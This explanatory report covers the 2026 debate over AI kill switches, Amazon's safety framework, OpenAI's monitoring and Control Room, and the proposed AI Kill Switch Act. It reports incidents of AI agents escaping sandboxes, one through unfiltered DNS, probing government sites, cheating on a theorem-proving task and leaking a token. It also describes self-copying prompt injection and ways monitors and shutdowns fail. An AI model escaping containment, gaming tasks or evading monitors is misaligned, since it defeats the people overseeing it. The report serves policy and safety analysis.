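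On 30 November, a week after Garman's post, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits would rise in steps. A company could pass each one only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it.

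Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Every company could calculate it, but skill at predicting text is only indirect evidence of what a model can do with a network connection. They also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They argue that all companies must follow the same rules, because otherwise careful ones fall behind. OpenAI itself paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped from a training sandbox, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

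### Amazon's statement of 17 September

Amazon responded to the debate on 17 September, five days after Amodei's first essay, in a short statement a spokesman sent to news organisations. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," he told Reuters. IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, identifies him as Tom Parnell and reports the rest of the statement. Parnell said developers should release only models that are ready and safe to use, which takes rigorous testing and strong safeguards. He warned of risks if developers did not do this collectively, and said Amazon believed the industry would work with government on suitable protections. He added that AI already brings customers real value, which makes it important to get this right.

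It isn't entirely clear what Parnell meant by doing this collectively. Reuters took the phrase to be about progress in developing AI. In the Chinese version, it comes right after the sentence about testing and safeguards, which suggests a simpler meaning, that one careful company is not enough if the others release unsafe models. If so, Amazon agreed on an important point with Amodei, whose plan also depends on companies acting together.

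Amazon neither called for a slowdown nor openly rejected one. It rejected the idea that safety and progress conflict, and on that view there is hardly any need to ask how much progress to give up for safety. Altman had said the opposite that same week, when he described safety measures as a sacrifice worth making. Amazon's rule could still slow companies down, because a company that follows it has to hold back a model until it is ready. But Amazon named no tests and did not say who would decide when a model was ready, so a company in a hurry could claim to be following the rule already.

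A more serious weakness is that the rule applies only to release. The research model behind the Hugging Face breach was never meant for the public, and it did its damage while OpenAI was testing it. Testing before release is the right way to protect customers from a bad product, but it protects outsiders from a model that is dangerous during testing only if the tests are run within limits the model can't get past. Amodei's embedded evaluators would look at a company's training as well as its finished models, which is closer to the stage at which the breach began.

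On the role of government, Amazon was between the two camps. Its claim that progress and safety go together is close to Huang's remark that companies can have both at once. But Huang wanted no new laws, while Amazon expected to work with government on protections. A middle position also suited Amazon's business. Bloomberg reported that observers don't usually consider Amazon's own models direct rivals to the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese companies. A slowdown at the frontier would probably hurt Amazon more as a supplier of computing to the companies ahead of it than as a developer. But siding openly with Huang and Zuckerberg would have meant contradicting Anthropic and OpenAI, two of its most important customers.

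### Amazon's own safety framework

Amazon had already set out more exact rules for its own models. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model without suitable safeguards if the model passes a "Critical Capability Threshold", a level of ability at which it could do severe harm. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD, lists the areas these thresholds cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research.

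Amazon tests for these abilities during training, before release, and again before any major update that could make a model much more capable. It tries to find the most a model can do, rather than what it does for a typical customer. Some tests are automated question sets that allow comparison between models. In others, called red teaming, experts try to get the model to do something dangerous. The tests also include uplift studies, which generally compare what people can do with and without a model's help. According to the framework, one test will usually not be enough to show whether a model has reached a threshold. If a model has reached one, safeguards must be in place before Amazon deploys it, and after release Amazon uses automated detection and filters to catch misuse.

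Amazon had two outside organisations test Nova Premier, one of its own models. Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, assessed the weapons risks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, looked at the automation of AI research. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach alongside Redwood Research, and Amodei names METR as an example of an evaluator that could be embedded in AI companies. For Amazon, METR assessed a particular model, whereas an embedded team would stay in the company and watch how it trains and tests everything.

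The framework gives the September statement some of the detail it lacked. A stated threshold is much harder to evade than a promise to release models when they are ready. The framework somewhat resembles the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, since both require safeguards before a company goes further. But their limits would apply to how capable a model may become, and every company would share them. Amazon decides for itself what counts as a threshold and whether its models have reached it. Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that this kind of self-regulation would not work, and using outside testers only partly answers them because Amazon still makes the final decision.

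The framework would also have been of limited use against a breach like the one in July. A model able to break into Hugging Face would very likely meet the threshold for offensive cyber operations. But Amazon describes the framework largely as protection against misuse, which normally involves a person with bad intentions, and no such person was behind the July breach. Amazon commits to adding safeguards when it deploys a model, and OpenAI had not deployed the one that did most of the damage. The environment in which a company runs its tests would matter more. Amazon told the OECD that it tests its frontier models in secure computing environments with controlled access. OpenAI had tested its sandbox too, so the useful question is how well such an environment can contain a model that is trying to leave it.

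### Garman on data centres and hostile states

Garman joined the debate over the pace of AI development at the beginning of October with a long blog post about data centres. More than 100 proposals to suspend their construction were under consideration across the United States. He argued that the economy, national security and ordinary people all stood to gain from AI and therefore from data centres, and that wrong decisions could put the country behind permanently. He also claimed that hostile nations were deliberately spreading misinformation about data centres "to trick us into slowing down". Woollacott (2026) reported the post for IT Pro in *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'*.

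In support, Garman wrote that social media and round-the-clock news help myths to take hold "faster than ever before". That is plausible, but it does not show that a foreign government started these myths. Evidence for his claim would have to link a particular campaign to a state. To explain the proposed moratoriums, it would also have to show that the campaign changed minds in the places considering them.

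Even if there were good evidence of a foreign campaign, the local objections would still need answers. A hostile state can repeat true complaints as well as false ones, and a resident who fears a higher electricity bill still needs to know whether the bill will go up. Garman accepted that any change raises "important questions", so he was not dismissing every critic as a dupe. But his employer was spending more on data centres than ever before, and a claim that opposition to them serves the country's enemies needs better support than a general warning about social media.

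Stopping a data centre and pacing AI models are separate proposals, though both would restrict the business that Garman runs. His October post reflected a fear that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down, which supporters of pacing had already considered. Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the country's lead in AI, partly because he wanted companies in democratic countries to act together. Altman said more bluntly that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

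## How an emergency stop for AI works, and the bill that would require one

While the heads of AI companies argued about how fast to develop AI, Congress already had a narrower bill before it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies train models as quickly as they liked, as long as they could shut them down. Even President Trump, who had called the safety fears a hoax, seemed to assume they could. "We'll have a little gear," he said. "Boom." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him and explains that no such button exists, because a strong AI system runs on many computers at once and there is "no single plug to pull". Companies do have ways to stop an agent or a model, but these vary greatly in how much they shut off and in what has to go right for them to work.

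### From one agent to every chip

The smallest stop pauses one agent. Once the program that runs the agent stops calling the model, the agent can't plan or request anything more. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that does this for agents on long tasks. It checks everything the agent has done so far for signs that the agent is getting around a limit, and it can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user lets the agent continue.

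A pause like this is a minor disruption, so a company can set it to trigger on slight evidence. But with too many false alarms, users would click "continue" without reading, the problem Brandwine described at Amazon. The pause also works only if the monitor detects something. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks every time and missed half of them in all ten runs. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The figures appear to come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and newer monitors may well do better.

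Pausing an agent also doesn't stop anything it has already started, which may include a program on another machine or a second agent acting on its instructions. In September OpenAI described a kind of prompt injection that copies itself. Hidden instructions lead a compromised agent to repeat them in its output, and the next agent to read that output does the same. OpenAI had produced this only in simulations and had seen no effects outside them, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). If it happened in a company's live systems, someone would have to find and pause every agent that had read the instructions.

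A second way to stop an agent is to take away its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. Agent Kill Switch does this. It is a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. In the accounts office, the payment system would reject the agent's next transfer even if the agent were still running. MuleSoft told Axios that the halt order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

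That is believable for credentials MuleSoft knows about, but agents can find others. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data from the US Census Bureau with developer keys they had found online. Those keys would have kept working even if OpenAI had cancelled every key it had issued to the agents. In another case, an internal OpenAI model that was trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task publicly posted a researcher's access token for the code-sharing site GitHub. Stopping the agent after that would not have been enough, because somebody also had to cancel the token before a stranger used it.

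A company that runs its own models can go further and refuse to run a model at all, for one job or for every job. OpenAI built a system for this in the autumn of 2026. This kind of stop works only if every use of the model passes through a point the company controls. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this stop for good. A thief who copied the weights would also escape it, as would a model that managed to copy its own weights to someone else's computers.

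Where the company still controls the machines, it can also cut their power or network connection. "You literally unplug a cable," said Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Hall quoted him in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American. Vermeer thinks such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. But somebody has to know which machines the system is running on and be able to reach them. Cutting the power to stop one agent might also take down other services on the same machine, such as a shop's website.

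Vermeer thinks stopping every copy of a system would be "an almost impossible thing to do" if the copies were running in many countries, in buildings with different owners. For the worst cases, he has looked at a speculative alternative that would use "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system. Whoever released these agents would need to be very sure they could stop the agents too.

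The most far-reaching proposal is to build the stop into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could need a message every minute to keep working. Every other kind of stop requires somebody to find the system and send it a command, but the authorities could use this one by withholding the messages. That would stop even a copy they had never located, provided it was running on such chips.

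The idea predates the events of 2026. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that AI chips run only with a valid operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal for a small extra processor to hold the licence, which a regulator might have to renew periodically. A chip could disable itself if anyone tampered with it.

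Some chips already have versions of this technology, according to the think tank, but their makers would need to harden it against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Countries would also have to agree that all cutting-edge AI chips should have it. Until then, a rogue system could run on chips made without the mechanism, including all the ordinary ones already in use. HotHardware warned that the mechanism would be an obvious target for hackers and that a repressive government could use it to shut down projects it disliked. Because the chips would stop whenever they lost the signal, a trivial fault in the signal would shut down every machine that relied on it within a minute.

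### OpenAI's halt system and its autumn pause

OpenAI has published more than most companies about its emergency stop, partly because it has had to use one. An AI monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and can raise an alarm. Under the rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach, staff must then pause the agent's activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

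The rule makes a pause the default, so staff don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they stop it. This matters at three in the morning, when the person on call may understand very little of what the agent is doing. Half an hour is still long enough for the invoice agent that paid a bill every three seconds to make 600 payments. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to get to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Its alerts add about a fifth to its computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

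A real escape tested the procedure on 20 September 2026. An agent was working on a research question in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It used the search tool it had been given, then tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. But the environment did not properly filter DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the agent used this gap to send its question to an online chatbot.

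The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) discussed the delay in the context of the push in Congress for kill switches. OpenAI had been slow to notice its agents' activity in July, but in September the delay was in stopping the agent. OpenAI considered the September escape, which revealed the faulty shutdown, less serious than earlier incidents, and a question to a chatbot does sound fairly harmless.

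A company could find this out even more easily by testing its emergency stop before it needs to use it. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. It compares these drills to the hourly tests of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Stopping every service at once would be disruptive, and hospitals or power companies that had come to rely on AI would need warning. A company could run the same drill on its own research jobs with far less disruption. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies also have to decide in advance how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

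OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models and had stopped running them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that OpenAI had halted development for the second time in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

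During the pause, OpenAI investigated the escape and blocked the route in two independent layers. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned a new one with more work on alignment. 北京商报 reports that the abandoned run had already penalised this kind of escape, but the agent escaped anyway. This somewhat supports Brooker's view that training cannot guarantee safety, although we can't know from one escape how many others the penalty had prevented.

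In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work its models do in research and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A model produces its output in response to a stream of requests, and each request now needs permission. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job makes its next request, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these steps and attributes the 35 seconds to the way the software stores permissions. It remembers recent permissions for a short time instead of checking at every request, so a cancelled job can run until that memory expires. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

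Two features make this design more reliable than the shutdown that failed in September. OpenAI enforces the stop in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build one into an experiment. And if Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research until Control Room is working again. This is the same principle as Nitzberg's chip, applied within one company. An agent that knocked out Control Room would only halt itself and other frontier research. To keep going, it would have to forge a permission, which is presumably much harder.

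At one payment every three seconds, the invoice agent would make about 12 payments in 35 seconds, compared with 3,000 in two and a half hours. The delay still matters for larger groups of agents. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If each agent acted every three seconds, together they would act more than 100,000 times before the stop took full effect. Control Room also can't stop a program that an agent has left running on someone else's server. It covers OpenAI's research but not its public products, which have separate emergency arrangements.

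OpenAI does not treat this as its main protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes four layers of defence: alignment, security and containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It uses three nested barriers to keep training off the internet, and sets its own strongest models to look for ways out. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the monitoring system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

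Once OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. From then on, the company depends much more on alignment and monitoring, because containment would make the model useless for the job. An emergency stop matters more at this stage than in the sandbox because fewer other barriers restrict the model, but it is also harder to use without interrupting people's work.

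### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The draft on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill is still often described as a response to the breach, which certainly gave it publicity.

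The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions. It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at the going price of cloud computing in the United States. It makes the system available to others, for example as an online service. It and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. A company that offers AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, partly to avoid burdening small businesses.

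The bill would almost certainly cover OpenAI and Anthropic. It would probably cover Amazon too, even without counting Amazon's own models, because the definition includes companies that operate a model as well as those that built it, and AWS offers models on Bedrock. A developer that published its weights and earned little from hosting the model would probably fall outside the bill. That exclusion may be sensible, since the developer could not carry out a shutdown order.

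The companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version before switching anything off. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. Under its wording, OpenAI might have complied on the morning of 20 September even with a shutdown that didn't work.

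Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. This reporting requirement could be as useful as the switch. According to TechSpot, one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, and the authorities there heard about it only in September.

Only the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Any of four things would count:

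- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

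These incidents do not count if they happen during red-teaming or other structured testing. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify this.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe all of it after 25 days. AWS made an operating profit of roughly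 $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the same fine would be about a tenth of its daily operating profit.

### The sponsors' case

Lieu's argument starts from the fact that no federal rule requires developers of powerful models to be able to stop them, and the government had no clear procedure for ordering a stop. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new models from Anthropic (Roll Call, 2026). *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) calls this an awkward use of an export law and says the models' hacking abilities prompted it. Lieu would rather have a law written for the purpose, with stated grounds and a right of appeal. This is a good argument even for people who doubt that AI will go rogue, because a government that wants to stop a model will look for some law that lets it.

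Lieu also said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport. Moran, more conservatively, said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", while stewardship meant that people kept the ability to control it. Their announcement cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. That result is not very informative, since hardly anyone would say they wanted a machine without an off switch. It is harder to decide who should be allowed to use the switch.

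Some supporters expect the bill to speed up AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who thinks companies that can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. Garman also compared the emergency stop to a car's brake and wants companies to move quickly, but he was warning against depending on the brake, while Beall wants the law to require it.

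Support also came from inside the industry. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems, according to Hall. Such a rule would cover Anthropic, which had already had two models shut off under the export law and might reasonably prefer a known procedure. A switch is also fairly easy for a large AI company to accept, because a company that runs its models on machines it controls can already stop them. The bill would mainly change who can give the order.

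### Objections to the bill

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that calls for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who triggers the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The bill is quite clear about who triggers the switch, because it names the official who decides and those the official must consult. It also lists what an order can shut off, though the official would still have to choose how far to go. It is much less clear about when an order would be justified.

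The loss-of-control ground has no minimum level of harm. If a customer's agent pursued a goal nobody intended but did no damage, the Secretary could apparently declare a covered incident. The only limit would be that the response had to be proportionate. The concealment ground is difficult to apply because an official must decide what a model was hiding and, in some cases, what it intended. Researchers disagree about how to establish that even when they have weeks and full access to the model.

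In other ways the definition may be too narrow. Lieu's office presented the bill as a remedy for the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic case. But OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, and the bill excludes structured testing. A regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had by then left, but lawyers could be arguing that point while an attack was going on. The Anthropic case fits the definition even less well, because the government was worried about what the models were able to do, and having an ability does not count as an incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but its emergency power applies only once a covered incident has occurred.

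Better drafting could fix much of this. Congress could set a minimum level of harm for an order and include tests that spill over onto other people's computers. The difficulty Nitzberg raised with Hall would remain, because people would still have to decide whether to use the emergency stop, possibly before they had all the information. OpenAI's 30-minute rule deals with this by making a pause the default. That works for a research job that the company can restart the next day, but it would be a bold rule for a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

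Vermeer objects that companies would not want to use the switch, even where it is easy to build. He told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" with using it, because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. OpenAI's autumn pause is partial evidence against him. The company stopped work on its best models for eleven days without a legal order, and said that this put it at a disadvantage. But it was under intense public scrutiny after the summer, and it kept its products running. Shutting down a misbehaving main product, with no journalists watching, would be a much harder choice.

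Under the bill's emergency power, the government could order a shutdown that a company was reluctant to make, which addresses Vermeer's point. But governments also have reasons to hesitate. The week OpenAI announced its pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. An administration that thinks this way might not use the power.

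Other critics fear the opposite, that someone would use the switch too readily or turn it against its owners. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has shut down air traffic control and locked out its human operators, a scenario it treats as science fiction. The danger its title warns of depends a good deal on the kind of switch. A single signal that could turn off every AI chip would be a tempting target for an enemy. The bill would instead have each company keep its own means of stopping its own models, so an attacker would have to break into the companies separately. A mistaken order could still do real damage during the days before the Secretary or a court reversed it, especially if hospitals or banks were using the model. The graduated measures would reduce that damage if officials chose to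 use them.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. In August, Lieu said that Congress had to pass it before the end of the year because AI agents were already breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Lieu and Moran would have to introduce it again.

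## Garman's argument of 23 November 2026, step by step

Garman published his post four months to the day after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. He starts with a claim about trust, makes the comparison with a car, sets out rules for permissions, testing and monitoring, and ends by encouraging companies that follow them to be bold. Most of this is good advice for AWS customers who run agents. It is much harder to defend the claim that good engineering can control what happens whatever model is involved.

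### Promises and controlled outcomes

Bensinger reported for Reuters that Garman wrote, "We've learned that trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions." Garman argued that it comes from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them", and that this principle "applies directly to AI".

AWS learned the lesson from keeping its customers apart on shared machines. It typically runs each customer's programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that hardware and software isolate from the others on the same server. AWS therefore doesn't have to rely on customers' promises to behave, or know whether the program next to a bank's is a game or a virus, because neither should be able to read the bank's data. The words "our intentions" suggest that Garman was also thinking of AWS's own staff. A bank would rather use a system that its supplier's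 employees can't look into than rely on their promise not to look.

The bank still has to trust AWS to have built the barrier properly, since it can't take the servers apart to check. But Garman's approach has an advantage, because outside auditors can test how well a barrier works in a way that nobody can test a company's motives. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that asks the public to believe in its good intentions.

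However, AWS's experience supports a narrower claim than Garman's. The barrier between customers protects them from each other. It does not help if a fault in the bank's own program pays the wrong people, because the program is using access that the bank gave it. AWS has long told customers that it secures the cloud itself and that they must secure what they run there. Much of the trouble with agents is therefore the customer's responsibility, because an agent that deletes a live system or pays a fraudster usually does so with permissions that somebody granted it. AWS acknowledged some of this in its four security principles for agents, which say that agents raise "new questions for information security".

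### The two brakes

Garman compares AI systems to a car, whose main brakes, steering, suspension and navigation are "engineered to work together", with an emergency brake "as a last resort". He wants companies to build AI systems in the same way. This is hard to argue with as advice about where to put most of the effort, because a driver can't safely rely on the handbrake at every corner.

Like Reuters, other outlets ran headlines that turned the comparison into a choice between the two, such as Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* (2026). The headline of Skai.gr's Greek report, *AWS* (2026), says AI safety doesn't need an off button at all, although the article explains that the handbrake is there for when everything else has failed.

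US federal safety standards require new cars to have both kinds of brake. A car must have a parking brake that can hold it on a steep slope, however good its main brakes are. The main brakes must also be able to stop the car, over a longer distance, after part of the hydraulic system has failed. Someone could agree with everything Garman wrote about cars and still want Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act. Garman and the bill's sponsors differ over what deserves most attention, but his argument isn't a reason to do without an emergency stop.

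The comparison might justify more regulation than the bill contains. Governments set standards for a car's main brakes as well as its parking brake, license drivers, and order recalls, but a shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds mostly decides for itself how good its controls should be.

AI systems are unlike cars in other ways. An AI agent can try to get around its controls, which no part of a car does. OpenAI's agents, for example, spent part of July looking for ways out of their sandbox. Carmakers can also test a design for years and then sell a million cars that behave alike, but a company may change the model inside its agent every few months, and the new model may respond differently to the same controls.

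A last resort also needs regular testing because people rarely use it. A handbrake cable can seize up if the driver never uses the brake, and OpenAI discovered in September that its automatic shutdown didn't work when an agent had already got out.

### How much an agent should be allowed to do

Garman's most specific rule limits an agent's permissions. "At most, an agent should inherit the permissions of the human operating it," he wrote, and in many cases the agent should have "significantly more constrained permissions" than that person.

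Suppose a clerk at an online shop is allowed to refund up to $500 and delete customer records. The clerk operates an agent that handles small complaints, which never call for a refund of more than $50. Garman's upper limit would let the shop give the agent all of the clerk's permissions. Least privilege, which he recommends for many cases, would allow the agent only to issue refunds of up to $50, so it could not delete records.

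The upper limit matters when a task calls for something the clerk may not do. If a complaint required an $800 refund, a rule based only on the task would let the agent pay it, and the clerk could get around her own limit by asking the agent. Under Garman's rule, a manager would have to approve the payment.

AWS advises customers who connect agents to its services to assume that an agent "can do anything within its granted entitlements". The shop can use this assumption to work out its worst case. If an agent with the clerk's permissions issued a refund every three seconds, it could pay out $600,000 in an hour and then delete the records of the customers it had paid. With the narrower permissions, it could pay out at most $60,000 in an hour and could not delete the records. If the shop also limited the agent to 40 refunds a day, the shop could lose no more than $2,000 a day, and a person would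 have to handle any further refunds.

AWS's documentation is stricter than Garman's upper limit. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, as Amazon does with its agents, and only the permissions its automated work requires. It lists reusing a person's credentials as a common mistake. Garman's "at most" is consistent with this advice, but a hurried reader could mistake the upper limit for the recommendation and give an agent their own login.

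If ten clerks and their manager share one agent, it may need access to everything that any of them can see, including the manager's salary files. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that an agent that can't identify the user may return data that the user shouldn't see. Its remedy is to send the user's identity with the request, so that the database and the systems around it control what is released. If a clerk asks for the salary files, the database denies the request even if the agent has passed it on.

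Permissions that are harmless for a person can also be dangerous for an agent that is skilled at hacking. Companies often give employees more access than they need, which usually does no harm because people work slowly and rarely know how to exploit a hidden flaw. A clerk could use a faulty internal service every day for years without noticing that it offered a way onto the internet, but OpenAI's agents found such a way within weeks.

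Agents can also combine their permissions. Suppose one of the shop's agents can read customer records but can't contact anybody outside, while another can email customers but can't open the records. If the agents can message each other, a customer's address could leave the shop without either agent exceeding its permissions. Auditors worry about the same thing when two employees together get around a rule that neither could break alone. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this risk, so the shop would also have to control what the agents may tell each other.

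### Testing the controls and watching the agents

According to Bensinger, Garman called on developers to stress-test the controls on their models, because the software sometimes acts unexpectedly. He also said AI labs should monitor their models continuously and take steps to keep them within set limits.

A stress test is an attempt to make a safeguard fail before real use does. Someone testing the refund agent might ask for $200 in four parts, or forge a message from the manager. They might send two requests at the same instant, so that each passes the check on the daily limit before the system has recorded the other. They could also leave the model out and send bad requests straight to the payment system. This would show whether the $50 limit holds by itself or has only seemed to hold because the model never sent a larger request.

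Stress tests can find faults, but they cannot prove none remain. If the shop tries 1,000 attacks chosen at random and blocks them all, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and a capable model may find others.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the tests missed, including bad decisions that are within an agent's permissions. By recommending it, Garman in effect concedes that whether the controls hold may depend on what is running inside them, since there would be nothing to watch for if they controlled every outcome. It is probably fairest to read him as telling designers to build the controls as though the model might do anything, and then to monitor it anyway because the controls will have gaps. That is sound advice even if the stronger claim, that the controls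 hold whatever is running inside them, is false.

### The arithmetic of two safeguards

The car in Garman's analogy is safe because its parts work together, and engineers hope for the same from defence in depth. Two imperfect safeguards can work very well together, but only if they don't tend to fail in the same situations.

Suppose the shop's payment filter misses 3 per cent of bad refund requests and a separate monitor misses 5 per cent (both rates are invented). Out of 10,000 bad requests, the filter lets 300 through. If the monitor's 5 per cent miss rate also holds for those 300, then 15 get past both, which is 0.15 per cent of the original 10,000 (0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015).

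The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently, which means that a request that fools the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the monitor. The formula that always holds is:

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the filter failed)

At worst, the monitor misses all 300 requests that got past the filter. This is consistent with its 5 per cent miss rate, since it misses 500 requests in total. The monitor then adds no protection, and 3 per cent of bad requests succeed, 20 times as many as before.

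Cases in between are more realistic. Suppose a fraudster has altered the database that both safeguards use to check receipts, so 200 of the 10,000 requests come with forged receipts that fool both. Of the other 9,800 requests, the filter misses 100 and the monitor independently misses 300, so about 3 get past both. In total, about 203 bad requests succeed. Each safeguard has the same failure rate as before, but together they let through more than 13 times as many bad requests as they would if all their failures were independent.

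The shop therefore can't judge the two safeguards by testing each one separately. It has to test them together and avoid giving them a common weakness, such as a shared database or password. It should be especially wary of using the same AI model for the agent and the monitor, because a message that misleads one may well mislead the other.

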